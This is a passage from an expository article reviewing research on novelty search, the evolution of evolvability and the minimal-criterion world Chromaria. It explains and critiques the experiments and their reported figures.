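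Next they made the description cruder by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to about 17 million by 17 million, with 40 runs each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 tests. Performance suffered only on the two coarsest grids. The worst was the four-by-four grid, which distinguishes 16 behaviours and took 117,107 tests on average, about three times as many as the original version. Robots in neighbouring squares still count as more alike than robots at opposite ends of the maze, so the search can still find the stepping stones on a coarse grid.

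Finally, they described behaviour by the fitness score itself, so that two robots counted as different only if they ended at different distances from the exit. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. The program had the same information as in fitness-based search, but it rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. It succeeded more often than fitness-based search, for which the paper gives 3 successes in one place and 4 in another, but still far less often than the 39 successes. Measuring only the distance treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route as identical whenever they are equally far from the exit, which hides some of the stepping stones.

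Taken together, the runs suggest that the amount of detail matters less than which individuals the description lumps together.

### Learning to walk

A maze may suit novelty search unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder problem. They simulated a pair of legs that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The controlling network sensed only whether each foot touched the ground. A run ended early if the robot fell, and nearly all the first networks made it fall immediately.

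The fitness function, the squared distance from the starting point, gave a higher score to a robot that toppled forward than to one that began to swing its legs but fell on the spot, although walking develops from swinging the legs. For novelty search, the program recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so a new way of falling earned a high score. Once the population had tried the various ways of falling, a robot had to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

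Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The single best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from fitness-based search. Four-fifths of the novelty runs produced a gait with a regular swing, while more than 40 per cent of the fitness runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. The novelty networks were also smaller, with about 88 connections compared with 273.

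The novelty score took account of the robot's position every second, whereas the fitness function used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that fitness could not have used the extra data without favouring a particular style of walking. More importantly, the novelty score also tended to reward walking, because it compared positions on the ground. When most robots fall near the start, getting farther away is one of the surest ways to be different.

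Novelty search did not search unproductively with the two-legged robot, as it had outside the maze, even though no wall enclosed the ground. Gravity limited where the robot could go, as walls did in the maze, because a two-legged robot has to walk to reach an empty spot, while a wheeled one can simply keep driving.

### Whether the competition is gone

Novelty search drops the objective of reaching the exit, but arguably it still has an objective. Lehman and Stanley stress that it is not a random walk because it "explicitly maximizes novelty". In 2008 they wrote that the search simply moves towards what is new, with "no other explicit objective". In 2011 they repeated the sentence without the word "other". *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally states the aim as maximising the novelty score, as one would for any other objective.

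Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty, unlike a fitness function, does not specify where the search should end. A fitness function can mislead the search about how to get there, as when closeness to the exit leads it into a dead end. The novelty score cannot mislead the search in this way, because nobody knows in advance how to reach an empty region of behaviour space. The score also changes as the archive grows, so a behaviour that scores well at first scores poorly once similar ones have accumulated. Liu and colleagues regard this as an important difference from ordinary optimisation.

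This reply answers the charge that novelty search only swaps one target for another, but it does not show that the competition has ended. The networks differ, pass on their characteristics and reproduce at different rates because of how they behave, which meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. A robot that ends where many others have ended loses its chance to reproduce to one that ends somewhere less common. Biologists call the same arrangement in nature negative frequency-dependent selection, in which rare types have an advantage. Lehman and Stanley mention animals that prefer mates with a rare appearance, and write that novelty search uses the same reward scheme.

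The experimenter also decides what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot ended in the maze because, they explain, the goal was to reach a certain place. If they had recorded average speed or the number of turns instead, the same algorithm would have searched for new speeds or turn counts, and nothing would have pushed robots into new parts of the maze. The score left out the exit but still reflected the idea that location matters. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the general point that the diversity achieved by novelty search depends on the beliefs of whoever defines the behaviour.

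Learning the description from data does not remove this influence. In experiments with a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life, *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules* found that a single fixed description biased the discoveries whether it was written by hand or learned. The paper concludes that what counts as interesting diversity depends on the observer.

### When the search has been everywhere

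Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search eventually behaves like a process that picks points in behaviour space uniformly at random. They modelled this and checked that the model was consistent with a classical novelty search experiment. Such a process is useful because a program cannot pick behaviours directly; it can only alter genomes, and small changes to a genome may have large effects on behaviour or none.

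The model also helps explain the open maze. If novelty search eventually samples all reachable places evenly, the share of robots that end near the exit depends on the size of the reachable area. If opening the walls makes this area a hundred times larger, only about one robot in a hundred ends inside the maze, and far fewer end near the exit.

Sampling behaviours evenly also does not favour good ones. This does no harm in the maze, because the experimenter needs only one robot to reach the exit and can discard the rest. It would matter more if each sampled behaviour were the way someone lived.

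In an enclosed space, the search eventually reaches every region. It can still find new points between the old ones, but these differ less and less from points already found. If the end points cover the floor of a maze evenly, having a hundred times as many reduces the distance between them, and therefore their novelty scores, to a tenth. If the threshold for entering the archive stays fixed, new entries must eventually stop. Lehman and Stanley recognize that novelty of this kind could continue indefinitely, since a robot can always end at a point where none has ended before. They admit that a human observer would find the result underwhelming, as the robot "simply navigates the maze and ends in a novel location".

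Selection continues after the search has reached the edges of the behaviour space. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that, long after this point, the search still produced individuals whose offspring varied widely in behaviour. However, greater variety among offspring does not enlarge the space.

### Larger and learned behaviour spaces

A larger behaviour space takes longer to exhaust. The 400-number description in the maze suggests that size alone does no harm, but a later paper, *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. The method it describes guards against this by restoring a fitness objective.

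*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) compared several relatives of novelty search that also reward quality, in behaviour spaces of 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. Methods that could calculate how a change to an individual would alter its behaviour did much better than methods that could not. One reason is that behaviour spaces quickly become sparse as dimensions are added. Some of the methods used an archive with 10,000 cells, which allows ten divisions along each of four dimensions but fewer than two along each of sixteen. That is too coarse to record much about where the search has been.

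Larger behaviour spaces also contain a smaller share of competent behaviours. *AutoQD* (2025) reports tests with a simulated two-legged walker in which a program worked out the behaviour measures itself. As the number of measures rose from one to four, good walkers made up a smaller share of those it found. The paper's explanation is that if half of the range of each measure is compatible with walking well, then half of all behaviours are good with one measure, but only a sixteenth are with four. The tests used only three random starting points, though this argument does not depend on them.

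Other researchers have replaced hand-written descriptions with learned ones. In *Expedition & Expansion*, Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues (2025) searched for patterns in Flow Lenia, a cellular automaton with continuous cell values and 235 parameters. They described each pattern with CLIP, a neural network that turns images with similar content into similar lists of numbers. Their version of novelty search starts from 1,000 random patterns. It then repeatedly picks a pattern from the archive, favouring novel ones, alters its parameters slightly and adds the result to the archive.

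Novelty search of this kind tends to slow down once it has used up the novelty that small mutations can reach, even though distant parts of the space remain unexplored. This exhaustion differs from the kind in the enclosed maze. To overcome it, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues periodically showed a sample of the patterns to a vision-language model and had it describe, in 5 to 15 words, a pattern that might exist but was not yet in the archive. A second search then tried to produce that pattern, starting from the closest one available.

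Over five runs, the combined method found more diverse patterns than novelty search alone. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues got the same result when they measured diversity with a different image network. They ran this check because a search can exploit quirks of CLIP to find patterns that score as novel but look ordinary to people. Patterns from the goal-directed searches had disproportionately many descendants, so they seem to have served as stepping stones. However, each goal-directed search took 350 rounds with 16 candidates, or 5,600 simulations, while an ordinary step takes one. The method also relied on objectives to revive stalled novelty, though these were temporary and nobody had fixed them in advance.

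Liu and colleagues ran two related searches side by side. Their maze tests still describe a robot by where it ends up, as Lehman and Stanley did in 2008. On a set of simpler artificial problems, when the searches exchanged individuals at a fixed rate, each found 8 to 46 per cent fewer distinct behaviours than it did separately. The loss was greatest when the two searches needed different genomes. When Liu and colleagues added a rule that pushed new individuals away from regions either search had recently explored, and adjusted the rate of exchange according to its results, both searches found more than they had separately.

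*Evolve to Inspire* (Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn et al., 2025) applies novelty search to image generation. A language model repeatedly rewrites a text prompt, and the method generates an image from each version and keeps the images whose CLIP embeddings are farthest from their neighbours. The final set contained an estimated 3.6 effectively different images on average, compared with fewer than 1.5 for methods that optimise prompts for a fitness score. Part of the gain came from a human-written list of ways to change a prompt, such as altering the lighting or the composition. Without that list, the average fell to 2.6.

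In longer runs, diversity levelled off after about 100 generations. This may be partly because the method keeps a fixed number of images, which limits how varied the set can be, and not only because the search ran out of new ones. About one image in a hundred also strayed from the subject of the original prompt. The novelty score didn't penalise this, and showing something else is an easy way to be different, as driving out through a missing wall was in the maze. Inch and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for irrelevance.

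## Simulated drift that raises the capacity to vary

In the hard maze, novelty search did far better than random selection, so the ranking mattered. But random copying can also change a population in a consistent direction. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) ran simulations without any ranking and studied how evolvability, the capacity of an individual's descendants to vary in form or behaviour, changed.

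Evolvability seems to have increased over the history of life, and biologists still debate why. Most explanations rely on selection; for instance, lineages that vary a lot may survive better in an environment that keeps changing. Lehman and Stanley propose two processes that involve no pressure to adapt. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (Turney, 1999) had already described a simple model in which evolvability can increase indefinitely under certain conditions, even though nothing selects for it directly.

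### Sorting by distance

Lineages whose offspring differ more from their parents spread faster through the range of possible forms. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a centrifuge, which separates particles by density. They divide the range of forms into niches and argue that those far from the starting point will mostly hold evolvable individuals.

Suppose the niches lie in a row, numbered in both directions from 0, and 42 individuals start in niche 0. Half belong to a slow lineage, whose offspring land at most one niche away from the parent. The other half belong to a fast lineage, whose offspring land up to three niches away. In each round, every individual leaves exactly one offspring and dies. The offspring is equally likely to land in any niche within reach, including its parent's. After one round, the expected numbers are:

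| Niches | Slow individuals in each | Fast individuals in each | Average reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −1, 0 and 1 | 7 | 3 | 1.6 |

Each lineage still has 21 members, so the average reach over all individuals is still 2, and it cannot change as long as everyone leaves exactly one offspring. The average over occupied niches also started at 2, when niche 0 was the only one, but it is now (4 × 3 + 3 × 1.6)/7 = 2.4. It rose because the slow individuals occupy only three niches, while the fast ones have four niches to themselves. In a large population, this average rises to about 2.5 after the second round.

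If the program instead drew parents at random, the average over individuals could rise or fall by chance but would not tend to do either.

A naturalist who collected one specimen from each niche would wrongly conclude that evolvability had increased. Lehman and Stanley call this apparent increase deceptive and advise caution about assuming that evolvability has increased in nature.

### Founding new niches

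Evolvability can also rise in the population as a whole if lineages multiply when they reach empty niches. In a second version of the example, the same 42 individuals each leave two offspring, and each niche keeps only six of the offspring that land there, chosen at random.

If we ignore chance fluctuations, each of the four outer niches receives six fast offspring and keeps them all. Each of the three inner niches receives 14 slow and 6 fast offspring, and the draw keeps 4.2 slow and 1.8 fast on average. The population is still 42, but about 29 are now fast and 13 slow. The average over individuals has risen from 2 to 2.4.

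Within a niche, a fast individual had no advantage over a slow one. The fast lineage grew because some of its offspring landed in niches with room for all of them. Lehman and Stanley call this a founder effect.

### The five simulations

Lehman and Stanley studied sorting alone in two simulations and added the founding of niches in three others. They averaged each result over 50 runs.

The simplest simulation has a fixed population of 40,000. Each individual consists of a niche, which is a position on a square grid, and an evolvability, which is the probability that this position shifts by one square in a generation. All individuals start in the centre with an evolvability of 0.05. Evolvability changes about once in a hundred generations, by at most 0.005 up or down. Over a run of 3,000 generations, a typical line of descent therefore moves about 150 times, and its evolvability changes about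 30 times.

As in the example, evolvability rose when Lehman and Stanley averaged it within each niche and then over all niches, but it did not rise significantly when they averaged it over individuals. At the end of the runs, the correlation between an individual's evolvability and its distance from the centre was 0.735.

The next simulation tests whether the same happens when evolvability is more than a number that each individual carries. The individuals are small neural networks that steer wheeled robots through a maze. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and took the square where a robot ended as its niche. Each network has 18 connections, and each connection can be excitatory, inhibitory or switched off. That allows 3<sup>18</sup> networks, or about 387 million, although Lehman and Stanley give the number as 38.7 million. To measure a network's evolvability,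 they took every network that differs from it in one connection and counted the different niches where those networks' robots ended.

Each run began with two million copies of one randomly chosen network, which then drifted for 250 generations. The population had to be this large because most random networks produce similarly trivial behaviour. Parents and offspring had similar evolvability, with a correlation of 0.770. Average evolvability again rose across niches but did not rise significantly across individuals.

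The third simulation returns to the abstract grid but lets the population grow. It starts with a single individual, each individual has two offspring, and each niche holds at most five individuals. Offspring that arrive at a full niche die. Average evolvability across individuals now rises too, and it rises faster than the average across niches did under drift. The correlation between evolvability and distance from the centre reaches 0.967.

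Lehman and Stanley then applied the same kind of limit to the small networks, and the average evolvability of individuals rose there too. From the fiftieth generation on, it was significantly higher than under drift. A whole run used 1,094,313 individuals on average, fewer than the two million in a single generation of the drifting population.

For the last simulation, they used NEAT, as in the novelty search experiments. They could not list every possible mutation of a NEAT network, so they estimated its evolvability from 200 random mutations. In a control, niches had the same limits, but the computer assigned robots to them at random instead of by behaviour. After the first 2,500 of 50,000 robot tests, evolvability was significantly higher when niches depended on behaviour than in the control.

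### Whether limited niches amount to selection

In the three simulations with limited niches, the limits cause selection, although Lehman and Stanley describe these simulations as free of adaptive pressure because survival within a niche is random. In the example with 42 individuals, a fast individual leaves 1.4 surviving offspring on average and a slow one leaves 0.6. This difference comes from their inherited reach, not from any advantage over others in the same niche.

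The control in the last simulation supports this reading. It assigned niches at random, so the population could still grow and fill niches, but an evolvable network was no more likely than any other to find an empty one. Without that advantage, population growth and limited niches did not produce the same rise.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that founding a niche "indirectly" rewards evolvability. In *Reconciling Explanations for the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wilder and Stanley (2015) later group limited niches with novelty search under the name "divergent selection", which has no fixed target and favours whatever is uncommon in the population. Lehman, Wilder and Stanley (2016) argue in *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability* that such selection plays a critical role in producing evolvability, citing the 2013 simulations as evidence.

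Only the two simulations with a fixed population come close to removing selection, and in those the average individual did not become more evolvable. The broader increase occurred only when lineages could multiply in empty niches. If the individuals stood for values, a population expanding into unoccupied territory would come to consist largely of the values most prone to change, even though nobody had chosen this and those values need not be better in any respect.

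### When the niches are full

Both processes need room to expand. Suppose the seven niches in the first example form a ring, so that a step beyond niche 3 leads to niche −3. The fast lineage spreads evenly around the ring after one round, and the slow one eventually does too. Every niche then holds equal numbers of both, and the average over niches falls back to 2. Lehman and Stanley likewise expect no increase in their abstract simulation with limited niches if every niche starts full.

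In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) ran that simulation on a grid of 401 by 401 niches whose opposite edges join. Evolvability rose again, confirming the original result, though Lehman worked on both papers. The rise stopped after about 2,000 generations, when the niches had filled up, and average evolvability then changed only by drift.

Evolvability kept rising when Lehman and Miikkulainen emptied all but five randomly chosen niches every few thousand generations, killing nearly the whole population. The survivors then spread across the grid again. Lineages that spread faster occupied more niches, so they were more likely to survive the next extinction. This is again selection for the ability to spread. More frequent extinctions led to higher final evolvability.

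Novelty search keeps evolvability high without such extinctions, even after it has covered a limited space. Doncieux and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, the hard maze and a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball around a closed arena. In the maze and the arena, they divided the floor into 2,500 cells, gave each network 5,000 mutated offspring, and measured what share of the cells the offspring reached and how evenly they spread over those cells. They compared two versions of novelty search with random selection, selection for reaching a goal, and a method that rewards only moving beyond the area already explored. Each run lasted 1,000 generations.

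Novelty search produced more evolvable individuals than any other method. Individuals under random selection had low evolvability, and their offspring tended to stay within a small area. This agrees with the 2013 finding that drift does not make the average individual more evolvable, although Doncieux and colleagues did not check whether individuals in distant places were more evolvable than those nearby. The method that rewarded moving beyond the explored area sometimes raised evolvability at first. Once the population reached the edges, the method favoured individuals whose offspring stayed there, and evolvability fell.

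Doncieux and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty scores falling wherever individuals gather. Regions explored long ago then become relatively novel again, which favours parents whose offspring land far away. To test this, they replaced the population with random networks partway through a run. Evolvability soon recovered if the record of earlier behaviours kept updating, but stayed low if they froze the record.

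Two earlier studies found that novelty search led to lower evolvability than selection for a goal. One, by Lehman and Stanley, used a two-legged robot, and the other used a maze with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that most mutated robots in these tasks fall or crash, so few can move from one novel behaviour to another, and that the populations may have been too small (only 25 individuals in the maze study). They did not test this explanation.

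### Variation that may not be useful

None of the five simulations in the 2013 paper tested whether the variation was useful. A network whose mutated copies crash in ten different parts of the maze counts as more evolvable than one whose copies all reach the exit. Some biologists would not call this evolvability. *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation* (Ogbunugafor, 2023) lists competing definitions, one of which requires a population to generate adaptive variation that promotes evolution by natural selection. The 2013 simulations cannot show an increase in evolvability in that sense, because no form in them is better adapted than another.

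Wilder and Stanley found that drift can leave many individuals with defective offspring. They simulated populations of 100 networks, each made of ten genes that switch one another on and off. A network counts as viable if it settles into a stable pattern. Under drift, nothing stopped nonviable networks from reproducing. After 2,000 generations, about 55 per cent of structural mutations produced a nonviable network, compared with about 8 per cent under every form of selection they tried.

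Wilder and Stanley also let populations evolve towards a target pattern that changed every 100 generations. The average individual in these populations could produce more different patterns by mutation than the average individual under drift. But its neighbours could produce largely the same patterns, because the whole population had clustered around similar networks. The drifting population as a whole could reach at least as many patterns. Selection for rare patterns did better than both, for individuals and for the population.

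Competition to fit an environment can either suppress or increase evolvability. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, point out that the 2013 result does not hold in niches where fitter individuals reproduce more. In their model, individuals inherit a mutation rate and compete on fitness within limited niches. When the environment was stable, the average mutation rate stayed below one ten-billionth, because mutations only made well-adapted individuals less fit.

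Selection in a changing environment can increase evolvability. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-copying computer programs became more evolvable in two ways. Higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new environments, while changes in the effects of their mutations helped them readapt to environments they had met before. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a similar result in bacteria. Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced populations to switch repeatedly between two ecological states, and one lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch. These results do not rule out the processes in Lehman and Stanley's 2013 paper. Lehman and Stanley accept that adaptive explanations may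 also be true and argue only that theirs needs fewer assumptions.

Evolvability and competence sometimes increase together. Lehman and Miikkulainen repeated their extinction experiment with wheeled robots in a maze and with two-legged robots. No robot earned extra offspring for reaching the exit or walking far, but runs with an extinction every 600 generations produced significantly better controllers for both tasks than runs without extinctions. With an extinction every 300 generations, the best walker went almost twice as far as the best from runs without extinctions. However, the niches in both tasks were squares on the ground, so a lineage could fill many of them only if its robots moved well.

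## Chromaria and Genesis, two worlds without a fitness score

Wilder and Stanley's drifting networks had many defective offspring because nothing stopped defective networks from reproducing. A minimal criterion, or pass-or-fail test, can stop them from reproducing without ranking the networks.

The idea came from novelty search's failure in the maze without outer walls. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search as a remedy. As Soros, Cheney and Stanley explain in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), a robot first has to show a minimal level of competence, such as staying inside the maze. Only robots that pass can be selected for novelty.

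This method still ranks the robots that pass the test. Similarly, the melody program would discard every melody with a note repeated more than twice in a row, then copy the ten remaining melodies that were least like the rest. Chromaria, a world that Soros and Stanley introduced in 2014, keeps the test but does not rank the creatures that pass it.

### Four proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria to test a theory. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system would have to meet:

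1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The way a system encodes individuals must not limit how large and complex they can become.

The first condition is meant to keep a population from degenerating. On Earth, a lineage dies out unless its members maintain working reproductive organs or cell machinery. In a computer, the program can make the offspring itself, so the criterion can be a task unrelated to reproduction. The first individual must already meet the criterion, or none could reproduce and the experiment would end. Most evolutionary algorithms instead start from random individuals and give nearly all of them some chance of reproducing.

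Soros and Stanley illustrate the second condition with giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees. If the ways of passing were fixed from the start, evolution could not keep moving beyond the first simple individuals, and no designer could keep inventing new ways forever. The third condition follows from the second. Individuals must decide for themselves where to try to pass, as a giraffe does when it walks to the trees, because a designer who decided for them would have to foresee opportunities that do not exist yet.

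Soros and Stanley's four conditions do not include fitness. They argue that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so judging some individuals as worse than others risks eliminating stepping stones. They regard fitness in nature as a by-product of the criterion that an organism must build a copy of itself. They do not claim that the four conditions are sufficient.

Other lists do include selection. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) summarises a 1999 list by Carlo Maley, who required both selection and continuing new adaptive activity. *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life* (2019) offers only an intuition that competition with other organisms is a strong form of selection likely to encourage open-ended evolution. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) requires an open-ended system to show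 increasing novelty and increasing learnability, but not to be evolutionary. It treats learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion.

Soros and Stanley adopt Standish's definition, which requires only continual novelty. They add that endless novelty must bring growing complexity, because the possibilities at any given level of complexity eventually run out. This is true of a process that never ends, but, as with the drifting melodies, it matters little in an experiment of practical length.

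### One life in Chromaria

Chromaria is a flat world of coloured pixels, with a white interior and a brightly coloured border. Its creatures, called Chromarians, are small coloured shapes. To reproduce, a Chromarian has to find a place that matches its colours and plant itself there.

Each Chromarian inherits two small networks. One determines its outline and colours. The other sets the connections of a much larger network, the controller, which can have up to 30,448 of them. The controller receives a compass reading and a grid of ten by ten colour readings, half from under the front of the body and half from the ground ahead. From these it determines the creature's turning, its speed and when it tries to plant. In the 2014 version, a life lasts at most 200 time steps and goes as follows:

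1. The Chromarian starts at the centre of the world and moves as its controller directs.
2. When the controller's planting signal is strong enough, the Chromarian stops for good. It gets only this one attempt.
3. The program compares the Chromarian's colours with those in its sensor field. The attempt fails if they differ too much, or if the Chromarian has hardly moved from its starting point.
4. A Chromarian that fails disappears without offspring. One that succeeds joins a queue of parents, and its body stays on the ground for the rest of the run.
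5. The parents take turns to produce one offspring each. A new parent enters the queue just ahead of its own parent, so everyone already there has a turn first.
6. The queue holds 100 parents. Once it is full, each newcomer displaces the oldest.

For the colour comparison, the program sorts every pixel into one of eight colours. It works out what fraction of the body and of the sensor field each colour makes up, and adds the differences. The total must be less than 1. A Chromarian that is half magenta and half blue would get these results:

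| Colours in the sensor field | Differences | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% magenta, 30% blue | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.4 | plants |
| 40% magenta, 30% blue, 30% white | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.6 | plants |
| 20% magenta, 20% blue, 60% white | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 | 1.2 | fails |
| 100% white | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 | 2 | fails |

Soros and Stanley describe this as a tolerance of 12.5 per cent, because 1 is an eighth of 8. But the fractions on each side add up to 1, so the total can never exceed 2. To pass the test, the body and the ground need to share only a little more than half of their colour, which is much less demanding than a true 12.5 per cent tolerance would be.

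Planted bodies change what later Chromarians can do. Suppose a mutant with some white on its body plants itself where the border meets the white interior. Its body becomes part of the ground, where creatures with a similar mixture of colours can match it, wherever they come from. Chromaria meets the second condition because planted bodies keep adding ways to pass the test, while the test itself stays the same.

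Soros and Stanley created the first Chromarian outside this process. They bred its appearance interactively, choosing among forms themselves, and then used novelty search to find a controller that could plant it. Neither human selection nor novelty search played any part in what followed.

### When the creatures cannot sense each other

The 2014 experiment tested the second condition by removing the new opportunities. In half of the 20 runs, Chromarians could sense only the original border and the white background, not each other's bodies. The colour test depends on what a Chromarian senses, so in these runs planted bodies created no new places to plant.

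Soros and Stanley used two worlds, each with its own first Chromarian. One world had a magenta and blue border, and the other had a cyan and blue border. They made five normal and five restricted runs in each world, and ended every run after 50,000 reproductions. To measure how much behaviour varied, they recorded positions at ten moments, 20 steps apart, and calculated the average variance.

| World | Path variance, normal runs | Path variance, creatures unable to sense each other | Reduction |
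|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 1,272.9 | 379.8 | 70% |
| Magenta and blue | 1,579.4 | 625.3 | 60% |

Both differences are statistically significant, and pictures of the worlds support them. The planted bodies spread out from the border and diversified in colour in every normal run but in no restricted run. The normal runs also shared an unplanned pattern. Mostly black Chromarians, absent at the start, tended to form a ring around the middle of the magenta world. Soros and Stanley ask why the ring seems inevitable but offer no explanation.

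The experiment gives good evidence that creatures in Chromaria diversify by using each other's bodies, but weaker evidence of open-endedness. Path variance measures how widely creatures spread out, so a population that had settled permanently into several different routes would also score well. Some of the reduction also follows directly from the restriction, because creatures with fewer kinds of ground to match tend to end up in fewer kinds of places. Soros and Stanley claim only initial hints of open-ended dynamics.

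They also did not run a version of Chromaria with competition, so the experiment cannot show whether ranking the Chromarians would have produced more novelty or less.

### Changing how strict the test is

In 2016, Soros and colleagues studied the first condition by varying how closely the colours had to match. They did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each, all starting from the same Chromarian. Each run took five to seven days.

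Some of the rules had changed since 2014. Offspring now started on top of their parents instead of at the centre, and could not plant successfully during their first 25 time steps. Those that planted successfully went to the back of the queue.

Ten of the runs had no criterion. Every Chromarian had an offspring, even if it never tried to plant, and the 25-step rule no longer applied. Only Chromarians that tried to plant left a body on the ground.

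Every 250 reproductions, Soros and colleagues sorted the parents in the queue into 216 bins by how much red, green and blue their bodies contained. They counted how many clusters the occupied bins formed and how many bins the population had filled by the end of the run.

| Required match | Runs | Separate colour clusters, average | Bins filled during the run, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1.34 | 51 |
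| 87.5% | 20 | 2.24 | 178.5 |
| 75% | 10 | 8.59 | 216 |
| No criterion | 10 | 12.16 | 216 |

The worlds hardly changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions when the required match was 95 per cent. The test allowed little departure from the colours of the first Chromarian, so the ground filled up with more magenta, blue and white. The creatures became more competent, but their way of life stayed much the same. Some evolved to turn left at an edge between magenta and blue and to plant at the next patch of white. The rate of successful planting roughly doubled in all runs with a criterion. Soros and colleagues compare the effect of a strict criterion to that of strong selection pressure, and point out that a criterion can be strict even when many individuals pass it.

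Without a criterion, the population failed in a different way. It was chaotic at first and more varied in colour than any other, but mutations that damaged the ability to plant no longer put a lineage at a disadvantage, and planting eventually disappeared in all ten runs. Chromarians followed simple paths with no apparent purpose, and many drove into walls. Once none of them tried to plant, no new bodies appeared on the ground and the visible world stopped changing, even though every creature was still reproducing.

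Soros and colleagues conclude that evolution had halted and that a minimal criterion is necessary for open-ended evolution. Their colour measure suggests a narrower conclusion. The breeding population remained scattered over many colour clusters, so its bodies stayed diverse after its behaviour had collapsed. New bodies might have been enough for open-ended evolution by Standish's definition. The runs do show that a skill disappears when reproduction no longer depends on it. Wilder and Stanley's drifting networks had also stayed varied while losing viability.

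Change was most orderly at the intermediate settings. With a required match of 87.5 per cent, Chromarians evolved more complicated colours, which made the ground harder to read. Many creatures then relied on their compass, moving in a smooth arc and planting when they faced a certain direction. Behaviour varied most in the runs that required a 75 per cent match.

The percentages are again misleading. If they use the same scale as in 2014, a required match of 95 per cent means a total difference below 0.4, so the body and the ground must share more than 80 per cent of their colour. A required match of 75 per cent means a total below 2, the largest possible, so a Chromarian fails only if it shares no colour with the ground. The colour test barely restricted planting in these runs, yet planting improved and behaviour was at its most diverse.

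In the 75 per cent runs, a Chromarian still had to survive its first 25 steps without planting and then try to plant. The runs without a criterion dropped both requirements along with the colour test, so the requirement to move and plant probably did more than the colour test to maintain the behaviour. The experiment did not include runs that kept this requirement but accepted any colours, which would help to separate the two effects.

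The two papers test only the first two of the four conditions. Soros later returned to the theory in a dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, which includes Chromaria experiments designed to validate the conditions.

### What still selects in Chromaria

Soros and Stanley say that Chromaria has no explicit competition. Chromarians can't eat each other, and two are never compared to decide which is better. Every Chromarian that plants joins the queue of parents and leaves it because of age, regardless of how well it planted. A newcomer may plant on top of an older Chromarian and cover its body, but the older one keeps its place in the queue.

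But lineages differ in how often their offspring plant successfully. Suppose two lineages each hold 50 of the 100 places, and 60 per cent of offspring plant successfully in the first lineage but only 40 per cent in the second. After every parent has had one turn, the first lineage has 30 new members and the second has 20. These 50 newcomers displace the 50 oldest parents, about 25 from each lineage. The first lineage now holds 55 places and the second 45. After another round, the split is about 62 to 38.

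This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions for selection. The lineages also compete in effect, because the queue has a fixed length and one lineage can grow only if another shrinks. This selection explains why planting improved in every run that had a criterion, even though no Chromarian was rewarded for planting better than its neighbours.

Selection also favours lineages whose offspring still pass the test after mutating, as it did among the melodies with no repeated notes. Under a strict colour test, these are the lineages whose colours rarely change. This may have added to the stagnation in the 95 per cent runs, since the test would have removed unusual mutants and also favoured parents that produced few of them.

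A minimal criterion lets a harmless novelty persist even if its owner does slightly worse than others, whereas a ranking would discard it. Soros and colleagues argue that this allows innovations with no discernible benefit to survive, and that any arbitrary cap on the share of individuals who may reproduce would restrict what evolution can create. In their view, competition in other worlds can be described as a harder criterion. In Polyworld, for example, creatures must live long enough to mate, which becomes harder once their neighbours have evolved to kill them for food.

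On this view, Chromaria and a competitive world differ in how much they require. Chromaria's requirement is explicit and adjustable, which is an advantage for an experimenter. But because the criterion tested only for planting, it protected only the ability to plant and any abilities that helped with planting. The creatures could have lost any other ability, including one the designers cared about, without any effect on their reproduction.

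### Robots and mazes that test each other

In Chromaria, the criterion applies to the creatures, and their surroundings change only as they leave bodies behind. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) let the surroundings evolve too. They kept a population of agents and a population of mazes, each with its own criterion. An agent can reproduce only if it solves a maze, and a maze can reproduce only if an agent solves it.

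The program checks only whether an agent gets through a maze, so the method, unlike novelty search, needs neither a description of behaviour nor an archive. Brant and Stanley report that a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them, and that the mazes became more complex while the agents learned to solve them.

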